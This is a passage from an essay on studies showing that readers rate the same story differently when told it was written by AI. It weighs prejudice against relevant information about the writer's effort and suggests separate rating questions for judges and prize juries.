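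A reader's enjoyment of a book can also differ from their judgment of its quality. Someone can race through a thriller and think it badly written, or admire *Ulysses* and give up on page 90. Haverals and Martin didn't ask participants how much they enjoyed a passage or whether it deserved a prize. They asked which passage fitted a style, and a passage can fit a style perfectly and still be bad.

### Prejudice or relevant information

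For some of the questions, the label effect looks like prejudice, because the words on the page are the same. Abel and Johnson's readers found the story more predictable when they believed that ChatGPT had written it. A label can't make a plot easier to foresee, so at least one group misjudged the text. Haverals and Martin similarly found that the same features of a passage counted for it under a human label and against it under an AI label, so those judgements were not descriptions of the text.

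But other questions, such as whether a story is "creative" or "authentic", are partly about the writer, so Dutton's point about achievement applies to them. If readers think J. Taylor spent two and a half hours on a story and Claude spent six minutes, they have a reason to admire Taylor more, but not to think Taylor chose better adjectives. The label also matters to readers who want contact with a real person.

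Beliefs about who wrote a story can also change how readers interpret it. Readers who believed that ChatGPT had written the story about the professor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect him to use AI for his own novel and be pleased with the result. They were treating the supposed author as a clue to the plot, as readers ordinarily do when they expect a happy ending from a romance writer. ChatGPT had in fact written the story, so only the other group was mistaken about the author.

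A label could also help readers predict whether they will like a text. Someone who has read ten dull AI stories can reasonably expect the eleventh to be dull, and may be right to skip it when there are so many other books. For short texts, the blind ratings weaken this reason for relying on labels, because ordinary readers who did not know the source often liked the AI's work as much as or more than the human work. The label is also most useful before reading, since once someone has finished a 200-word story, their own experience of it is much better evidence of its quality.

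So a drop in ratings can combine a mistake about the text with a sensible judgement about how it was written, and a single score out of seven can't separate the two. Researchers could instead ask first about the text's rhythm, clarity and surprise, then about the writer's skill and effort, and finally about whether the reader would want another book from the same source. If an AI label lowered ratings of the text itself, that would look like prejudice, but lower ratings on the other questions could be reasonable.

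A prize jury could do something similar by scoring the finalists before and after reading any declarations about AI. The scores would probably change, since *Beauty Is Human* cites evidence that people lower their ratings when they learn of AI authorship after a blind first impression. Each juror would then have to say whether the declaration had changed their view of the sentences or of who deserved credit for them.
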